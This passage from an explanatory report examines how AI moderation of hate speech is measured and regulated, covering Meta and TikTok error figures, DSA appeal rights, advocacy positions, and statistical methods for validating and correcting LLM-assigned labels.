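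An average can also improve while results for some groups get worse. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more in languages other than English.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 600 |
| Other languages | 200 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

Meta and its employees could therefore both be right. The overall figures could also hide differences between types of content, if the systems improved a lot on scams and not at all on hate speech, or between the groups that hate speech targets. Meta's statement doesn't break the figures down by any of these. It also compares AI with people, although Meta was already using older automated systems. AI can review far more posts than people can, and if it made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, it would make 74% more mistakes in total.

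The employees' accounts are good evidence that certain kinds of error occur, but they can't show how often. Staff hear mostly about cases that went wrong, and people whose teams are being cut have reason to judge the replacement harshly.

### What Meta's precision figures cover

Meta began to publish the precision of its removals in late 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta said that about one in ten removals was a mistake, but that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second rate is so low mainly because most posts don't come close to breaking a rule. The first is more relevant to someone whose post has been removed. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's counts for the quarter as over 36.5 million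 false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly 570,000 a day combined.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Average precision therefore didn't fall as AI took over more of the work, at least up to June, and on Instagram it probably rose. The narrower complaint about nuance and languages other than English could still be right.

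Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of removed content as violating or not, according to its *Precision* (2025). Sometimes a second person also labels the content, and a third breaks ties. The samples come from several languages and cover most, but not all, enforcement actions. The result is a single global figure for each app, across all of Meta's rules.

The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the number of posts Meta acted on, the share it found before anyone reported them, appeals and restored posts. It does not report precision for hate speech, and the overall precision figure for all removals is a poor guide to it. If 2% of all removals were for hate speech and half of those were wrong, while 92% of the other removals were right, overall precision would still be about 91%. The number of restored posts doesn't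 show how many removals were wrong either, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

A platform can also raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes, and pointed to a marked decline in Meta's proactive enforcement against hateful conduct. Meta had decided in 2025 to focus proactive enforcement on illegal content and the most severe violations. When more removals depend on user reports, the people under attack are more likely to see a post before the platform removes it.

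Prevalence is an incomplete measure of whether more hate speech is getting through, because it counts only what Meta's current rules forbid. Plain statements of hatred that Meta used to ban no longer add to it. Meta reported that prevalence was stable in most areas in the first half of 2026, and hateful conduct was not among the exceptions. Meta also said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards. If the measuring system misses the same coded insults as the enforcement system, those insults will stay up and won't appear in the statistics.

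That document also mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period in late 2025. A fault in an automated system can affect every post it handles until someone notices, whereas a human reviewer makes mistakes one post at a time. Such a brief fault barely changes a quarterly average.

### Automated removals on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms to do so twice a year. According to the European Commission, the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The format includes results by language, unlike Meta's precision figure,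 which is global.

TikTok's report for July to December 2025 counts automated decisions separately. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company removed about 112 million items in the EU. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. Applying these rates to the total gives about 105 million automated removals and 2.5 million mistakes in six months, or nearly 14,000 mistakes a day.

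These figures don't show that TikTok's systems are better than Meta's. TikTok's cover only automated decisions in the EU, and the total includes advertisements and shop listings, which often break much simpler rules than the one on hate speech. The figures also depend heavily on how a platform confirms a decision. A platform that counts every removal without a successful appeal as accurate will miss most of its errors. The 97.6% covers only content that TikTok acted on, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech the systems left up.

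### The right to a reason and an appeal

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give users a specific reason when they remove or restrict their content. Platforms must also disclose any use of automation to detect the post or decide what to do with it. An LLM can write such explanations cheaply, and the Oversight Board lists better explanations as a possible benefit of the new systems. However, a fluent explanation may not describe what led to the decision, especially if the model writes it after giving the label.

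Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to offer a free internal appeal to people whose posts they remove and to people who report posts they leave up. Qualified staff must supervise the appeal decisions, and platforms may not base them solely on automated means. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Deciding such an appeal in the EU without human involvement would breach Article 20. It would also be hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in March that people would keep a key role in these cases.

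Users who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others against the platforms' own rules. In the year to March 2026, users challenged decisions about hate speech more than those in any other policy area, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Decisions on hate speech | Cases in which the Centre saw the content | Platform was wrong, according to the Centre |
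|---|---|---|
| Platform left the post up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Platform removed the post | 77 | 45% |

The first result shows that platforms left up a thousand posts that independent reviewers found to break the rules, including attacks on Roma people, migrants and religious minorities. Davies (2026), writing for Euronews, presented this as a systematic failure by platforms to enforce their own hate speech policies. But people choose which cases to bring, and they tend to choose those they expect to win, so neither the 70% nor the 45% is the error rate for all reported posts. The 45% also has a margin of error of about 11 points. The report doesn't separate AI decisions from human ones.

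The large difference in the number of cases also does not show that missed hate speech is a bigger problem than wrongful removal. An organisation can report hundreds of hateful posts, while usually only the author contests a removal. The Centre also sees much less of the evidence on removals. Platforms failed to supply the content in about two thirds of its decisions on removed posts, and it could review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. In one it reviewed, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision.

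When a platform withholds the content, the Centre decides for the user by default, as it did in 72% of all decisions. These rulings may be worth little to the user, because they are not binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they carry them out. Decisions took 65 days on average, by which time most readers of a wrongly removed comment, or most targets of a hateful one, will have left the discussion.

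### Demands for more removal and for less

The Oversight Board's co-chairs conditionally welcomed Meta's plan in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues said it might reduce both kinds of error and expose human reviewers to less disturbing material. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The 13% and 10% figures that Meta released in November fall far short of this request.

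The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a public consultation in October. The Board asks how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which cases should go to a person, how well LLMs work in languages with little training data, and how outsiders could audit them. The guidance is meant for the whole industry. The Board will also draw on early access to Meta's new system, which should make its advice better informed than most. But the access is confidential, so other researchers may be unable to check the evidence behind its conclusions.

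The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in the United States, is mainly worried about over-removal. In 2020 it argued that platforms' growing use of automated moderation during the pandemic should be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that it wasn't temporary. In the second part of their article, the EFF recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, that companies regularly audit their systems for bias, and that people decide appeals. The recommendation on appeals goes further than the DSA, which requires human supervision but doesn't forbid an AI from drafting the decision.

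As evidence, York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents saying that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic on the platform. On that reading, precision was 23%, which is about what one would expect from a decent classifier when the target is rare. The figure is years old and isn't about hate speech, so it can't be used to judge how Meta's current LLMs perform in Arabic. The same documents also described frequent failures to detect hate speech, so the old systems both deleted harmless posts and missed harmful ones.

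CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism online, wants stricter enforcement. Its comment to the Board (CyberWell, 2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the caption celebrates the Holocaust without using a slur or naming a group. CyberWell also wants platforms to check usernames, comments and audio, and to apply the same rules to accounts with large followings.

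CyberWell and the EFF both want systems that interpret context better, and an improved model could partly satisfy both. For any given model, however, their demands conflict. CyberWell warns that people use jokes and disclaimers to get hateful posts past moderators, but a model instructed to be stricter about jokes would probably also remove more sarcastic replies from people under attack.

The law also affects whether a platform would rather risk removing too much or too little. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and other large platforms have signed an EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the European Commission treats the code as a benchmark for whether they manage risks as the DSA requires. This gives platforms a reason to remove hate speech quickly, which at their scale means using automation. The EFF asks lawmakers not to mandate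 automated moderation, either directly or in effect. But weaker legal pressure would probably leave more hate speech up, and cases that users took to Appeals Centre Europe suggest that platforms already reject many valid reports.

Wrongful removals could also become harder to avoid by switching platforms. Different moderation systems can give the same sentence very different scores, so a post that one platform removes may stay up on another. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on LLM moderation and human rights, points out that most platforms adapt an existing base model instead of building their own, so choices made in training one model can affect moderation on many platforms. If several platforms used a model that misread a dialect or reclaimed slur, people who use that language could lose their posts on all of them.

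## How can model labels be checked and corrected?

Suppose a researcher wants an LLM to label 100,000 comments from two online forums, to estimate how much hate speech there is and which forum has more. A few people can label 1,500 of the comments by hand. If the researcher picks those at random, they can use the human labels to estimate how often the model is wrong and correct the totals, but not to find out which of the other 98,500 labels are wrong.

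### The rule, the sample and the prompts

The first step is to write a rule that covers jokes, quoted slurs, and groups such as immigrants that a list of protected characteristics may leave out. Annotators and the model should get the same text, since otherwise they may disagree only because they followed different rules. A trial on a few dozen comments will expose gaps in the rule. For example, if two annotators disagree about the comment on the unpunctual neighbours, the rule probably needs a sentence on mild national stereotypes.

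Next, at least three people label each of the 1,500 comments without seeing the model's answers, which might sway them. The comments have to come from the same 100,000, because error rates measured on HateXplain or ETHOS may not hold for other data. The researcher can use 500 of them to choose a prompt and keep the other 1,000 for the final check, so that choosing the prompt doesn't inflate the measured accuracy.

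Simple random sampling works badly when hate speech is rare. If 1% of comments are hateful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten hateful ones, and a recall of 80% measured on ten comments has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when it estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Its daily sample favours widely seen and risky-looking items, and Pinterest then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. An item 20 times as likely to be selected as another counts one twentieth as much. An LLM labels the items, and people check part of the same sample.

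The researcher should write down which models and prompts to test, and how to choose between them, before seeing any results. For example, they could choose the combination with the highest kappa on the 500 comments. Running one or two of the other combinations on all 100,000 comments as well shows whether the answer depends on that choice.

The final check should report recall and false alarms separately for each forum and each targeted group. This usually takes extra labels, because a sample of 1,000 comments may contain only a few hateful ones about disabled people. Identity-swap tests need no new labels and can reveal large gaps between groups, but only on artificial sentences.

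### How the choice of model can produce a finding

Suppose 10% of the comments in each of two forums are hateful, and the model finds 80% of them in both. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless comments in the first forum and 6% in the second, where users often call each other by reclaimed slurs. The model therefore flags 9.8% of all comments in the first forum and 13.4% in the second. With 50,000 comments from each, this difference is about 18 times its standard error, so a significance test would wrongly suggest that the second forum has a higher rate of hateful comments. Even if 12% of the first forum's comments were hateful, the model would flag only 11.4% of all comments there, and the second forum would still look worse.

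In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often "LLM hacking" occurs, meaning that researchers reach a wrong conclusion because of their choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberately or by accident. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, three of them on hate speech, using 18 LLMs and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts, divided, for example, by the author's gender or by whether the text contained a certain keyword. They counted an error when the model's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

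| Type of error | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference | 59% | 32% | 93% |
| Reverses a difference | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 50% | 31% | 53% |

To get the overall risk, add the second and third rows, then average that sum with the first row. GPT-4o missed and reversed far fewer real differences than the tiny Llama model, but it produced false differences just as often. Random labels rarely produce false differences, because their errors don't depend on the group.

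Someone who tried every combination and reported only one could report a wrong result far more often. At least one combination produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses without a real one, hid a real difference in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. These high rates are partly explained by the number of combinations, at least 90 per task, and by the inclusion of some very weak models. Ninety independent tests at the usual 5% level would yield at least one false positive 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, which a reviewer would probably accept, at least one combination produced a false difference in 70% of cases and hid a real one in 68%.

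The accidental error rates probably overstate the damage somewhat. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, this counts as an error, even though a second set of human labels might also have given 0.06. Baumann and colleagues found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But this is weak evidence for a subject like hate speech, because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, leaving most tasks with perfect agreement. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

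They found that using 100 human labels and no LLM produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 38% for uncorrected LLM labels, with or without some human labels mixed in. The rate is low partly because a sample of 100 rarely detects any difference. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used an LLM. If 1,000 labeled comments are enough to answer the researcher's question, the other 99,000 may not need labels.

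### May the model replace an annotator?

Kappa and F1 have no natural threshold for acceptable agreement, because human annotators also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 150 comments.

Suppose Ana and Ben label a comment "hate", Carl labels it "not hate", and the model labels it "hate". The test compares the model with one person at a time by checking which of them agrees more with the other two people's labels. The model beats Carl because it matches both Ana and Ben, while he matches neither. It ties with Ana because they both match Ben but not Carl, and the tie counts as a win for both.

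Over all comments, let *ρ*ₘ be the share on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and *ρ*ₐ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if

*ρ*ₘ > *ρ*ₐ − *ε*

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of the model, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

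For example, if the model does better than Carl on 8 of 100 comments, worse on 12 and equally well on 80, then *ρ*ₘ is 0.88 and *ρ*ₐ is 0.92. The gap of 0.04 is within the allowance of 0.1, but with only 100 comments this could easily be luck (*t* = −1.3). With the same rates on 300 comments, the model would count as beating Carl (*t* = −2.3), even though it does slightly worse than he does. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person.

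At least one LLM passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, but none of the ten was about hate speech. The test's successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), includes a hate speech dataset and drops the requirement that the same people label every comment, which crowdsourced datasets rarely meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels per comment, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the human panel and the mixed panel. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human panel's agreement is 0.50, the mixed panel's has to be reliably above 0.45.

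None of the 11 text models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed on MHS with the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. This fits Sachdeva and Boudol's finding that LLMs flag MHS comments more readily than the median annotator, though a stricter threshold might bring some closer to passing. Yes-or-no labels also make the test harder to pass. In simulations with 200 items, only 82% of the models that were better than the people passed when there were two possible labels, compared with at least 98% when there were four or more.

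A model can pass the test overall but fail it for one group of annotators. Omar and colleagues found that four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations when all annotators were pooled. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed for Latinx annotators. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the comparison between the two forums will be correct. Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed the original test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

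### Correcting the estimated share

The model's flags consist of the hateful comments it finds and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of harmless comments that the model correctly passes. The share it flags is therefore

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

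estimated share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of 100,000 comments, the corrected estimate of the hateful share is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. Of the 10,000 flagged comments, about 5,300 are hateful and 4,700 are not, and the model misses about 600 other hateful comments.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If 941 of the 1,000 checked comments are harmless, the specificity has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A specificity of 0.936 would give an estimate of 4.3%, while 0.964 would give 7.4%. Dobi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. With a recall of 90%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the true one. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false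 positives. It reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction only once false positives are no longer negligible.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the model in the first example flagged only 4% of comments, the estimate would be −1.2%, so the specificity on these comments must be higher than 0.95. When a model misses most hate speech, the estimate is imprecise. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLMs that check AI agents handling transactions, estimates that if a model with a sensitivity of about 0.2 flags 10% of cases, between 29% and 56% could be defective. If such a model flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that there is no hate speech.

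A second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the model's average over all *N* comments and adds the average difference between the human label *y* and the model's label *f* in the *n* checked ones, counting "hate" as 1 and "not hate" as 0:

estimated share = (1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*).

Suppose that in the 1,000 checked comments the model flags 100 and people label 59 as hateful, including 53 of the 100 the model flagged. The average difference between the human and model labels is (59 − 100) / 1,000 = −0.041, so the estimate is 10% − 4.1% = 5.9%, as before.

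The estimate's margin of error is about 1.4 points. Using only the 1,000 human labels would give a margin of 1.5 points, so the 99,000 model labels barely reduce it. Giving the model labels less weight, by multiplying *f* by about 0.5 in both parts of the formula, reduces the margin to 1.1 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 1,800 of them. A more accurate model would help much more. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all comments and missed hate speech in another 0.5%, the margin would be below 0.8 points even without the multiplier.

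Prediction-powered inference fails if the checked comments aren't a random sample, unless the researcher reweights them. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use error rates measured on another collection, but only if the error rates are the same in both collections, which is doubtful for hate speech. Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct, so the corrected estimate can vary greatly with the choice of labels. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the model labelled 23.3% of posts as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% with the final reference labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's labels and 24.0% with the second's.

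### When errors differ between groups

A correction that is accurate overall can still be wrong for every group. In the two-forum example, the model's specificity is 98% in one forum, 94% in the other and 96% for both together. The table shows the results of correcting each forum with the combined figures.

| | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flagged by the model | 9.8% | 13.4% |
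| Rogan–Gladen, joint error rates | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Prediction-powered, joint difference | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Either method, applied to each forum separately | 10.0% | 10.0% |

For the two forums together, both joint corrections give exactly 10%. But prediction-powered inference leaves the false gap of 3.6 points unchanged, and the Rogan–Gladen correction widens it to 4.7 points.

Correcting each forum separately solves this but needs more labels. With 500 checked comments per forum, the corrected difference has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the researcher could not detect a real difference of two points. Errors in both shares add up when they are compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allowed for five points of error in each share, and the sign of only one of three differences remained certain. Separate corrections also work only for groups the researcher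 thought to check. If the model's errors differ by dialect rather than by forum, and the sample records only the forum, the same error can recur within each forum.

### Sending uncertain comments to people

Correcting the totals does not help a user whose harmless comment the model has flagged. People have to read the comments to fix individual labels, and the obvious place to start is with the model's least certain labels.

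This works only if the model is uncertain about the comments it gets wrong. Reiter and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with how often their labels matched other labels. For hate speech, stated confidence was off by an average of 11 points when used to predict agreement with the human majority, and by 16 points for agreement with a single annotator. It was off by only 5 or 6 points when used to predict whether the same model would give the same label in a different setup. High confidence is therefore better evidence that a model will repeat its label than that people would agree with it.

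Model labels can often be wrong even when the model's confidence is high. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) calculated an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's confidence from its answer probabilities, averaged over ten prompts. Of the labels with at least 85% confidence, 7% were wrong on tweets from the Davidson dataset and 35% were wrong on HateXplain. Nearly all the confident errors on HateXplain were false positives, so a platform that sent only uncertain posts to reviewers would have left these harmless posts flagged.

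Suppose the model in the running example gives low-confidence labels to 5,000 of the 100,000 comments, and 30% of those labels are wrong. Reviewing all 5,000 fixes 1,500 errors. If 4% of the other 95,000 labels are wrong, 3,800 errors remain. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the confident labels to estimate how many errors are left.

Disagreement between two models is also a useful sign of labelling errors. When Shubeli and colleagues selected the posts on which Llama and a smaller BERT classifier disagreed most, Llama was wrong on 40% of them, compared with 26% of posts chosen at random. But posts selected this way are unusually difficult, so researchers can't treat them as a random sample when correcting the totals.

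### Moving a classifier to new data

A platform may prefer a small classifier to an LLM because it is cheaper to run, but classifiers trained on one dataset often do badly on another. Shubeli and colleagues tested how to use a limited number of human labels to address this problem. They used three datasets: Davidson, HateXplain and HatEval, which contains tweets about women and immigrants. They trained BERT on one dataset and adapted it to another, covering all six ordered pairs.

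Without adaptation, BERT's average AUC on the new dataset was 0.67. Training BERT on Llama 3's confident labels for posts from that dataset raised the AUC to 0.86, close to Llama's own 0.87. The researchers then added human labels for randomly chosen posts, and the table compares this with using human labels alone.

| Human labels | Human labels only | Llama's labels plus human labels |
|---|---|---|
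| 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Llama's labels helped a lot when human labels were scarce, but very little once there were 2,000. The best combined method needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the pair of datasets, to beat the best result without human labels. Selecting posts strategically rather than at random made little difference on average. With 200 labels, the selection methods differed by less than 0.01 in AUC, so a team with a small budget can choose posts at random and use the same labels to measure errors.

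The test was easier than real moderation in some ways. The researchers left out HateXplain posts that annotators had called offensive. In the Davidson dataset, they counted many offensive tweets as hate speech and compared them only with inoffensive ones. A platform would still need labelled posts to set a threshold.

Adaptation failed on HatEval's official test set, where Llama's AUC was 0.76 but BERT reached only 0.66 or 0.68 after training on Llama's labels and 2,000 human ones. The main HatEval results came from different tweets, which the researchers had set aside from its training data. Earlier research had found that tweets with certain hashtags or terms were hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. BERT may have learned those patterns from the human labels and applied them where they no longer held. A platform can have the same problem when its users' language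 changes, even if all its labelled posts come from its own site. The safest posts to label are recent ones from the place where the classifier will run, with some kept out of training to test it.
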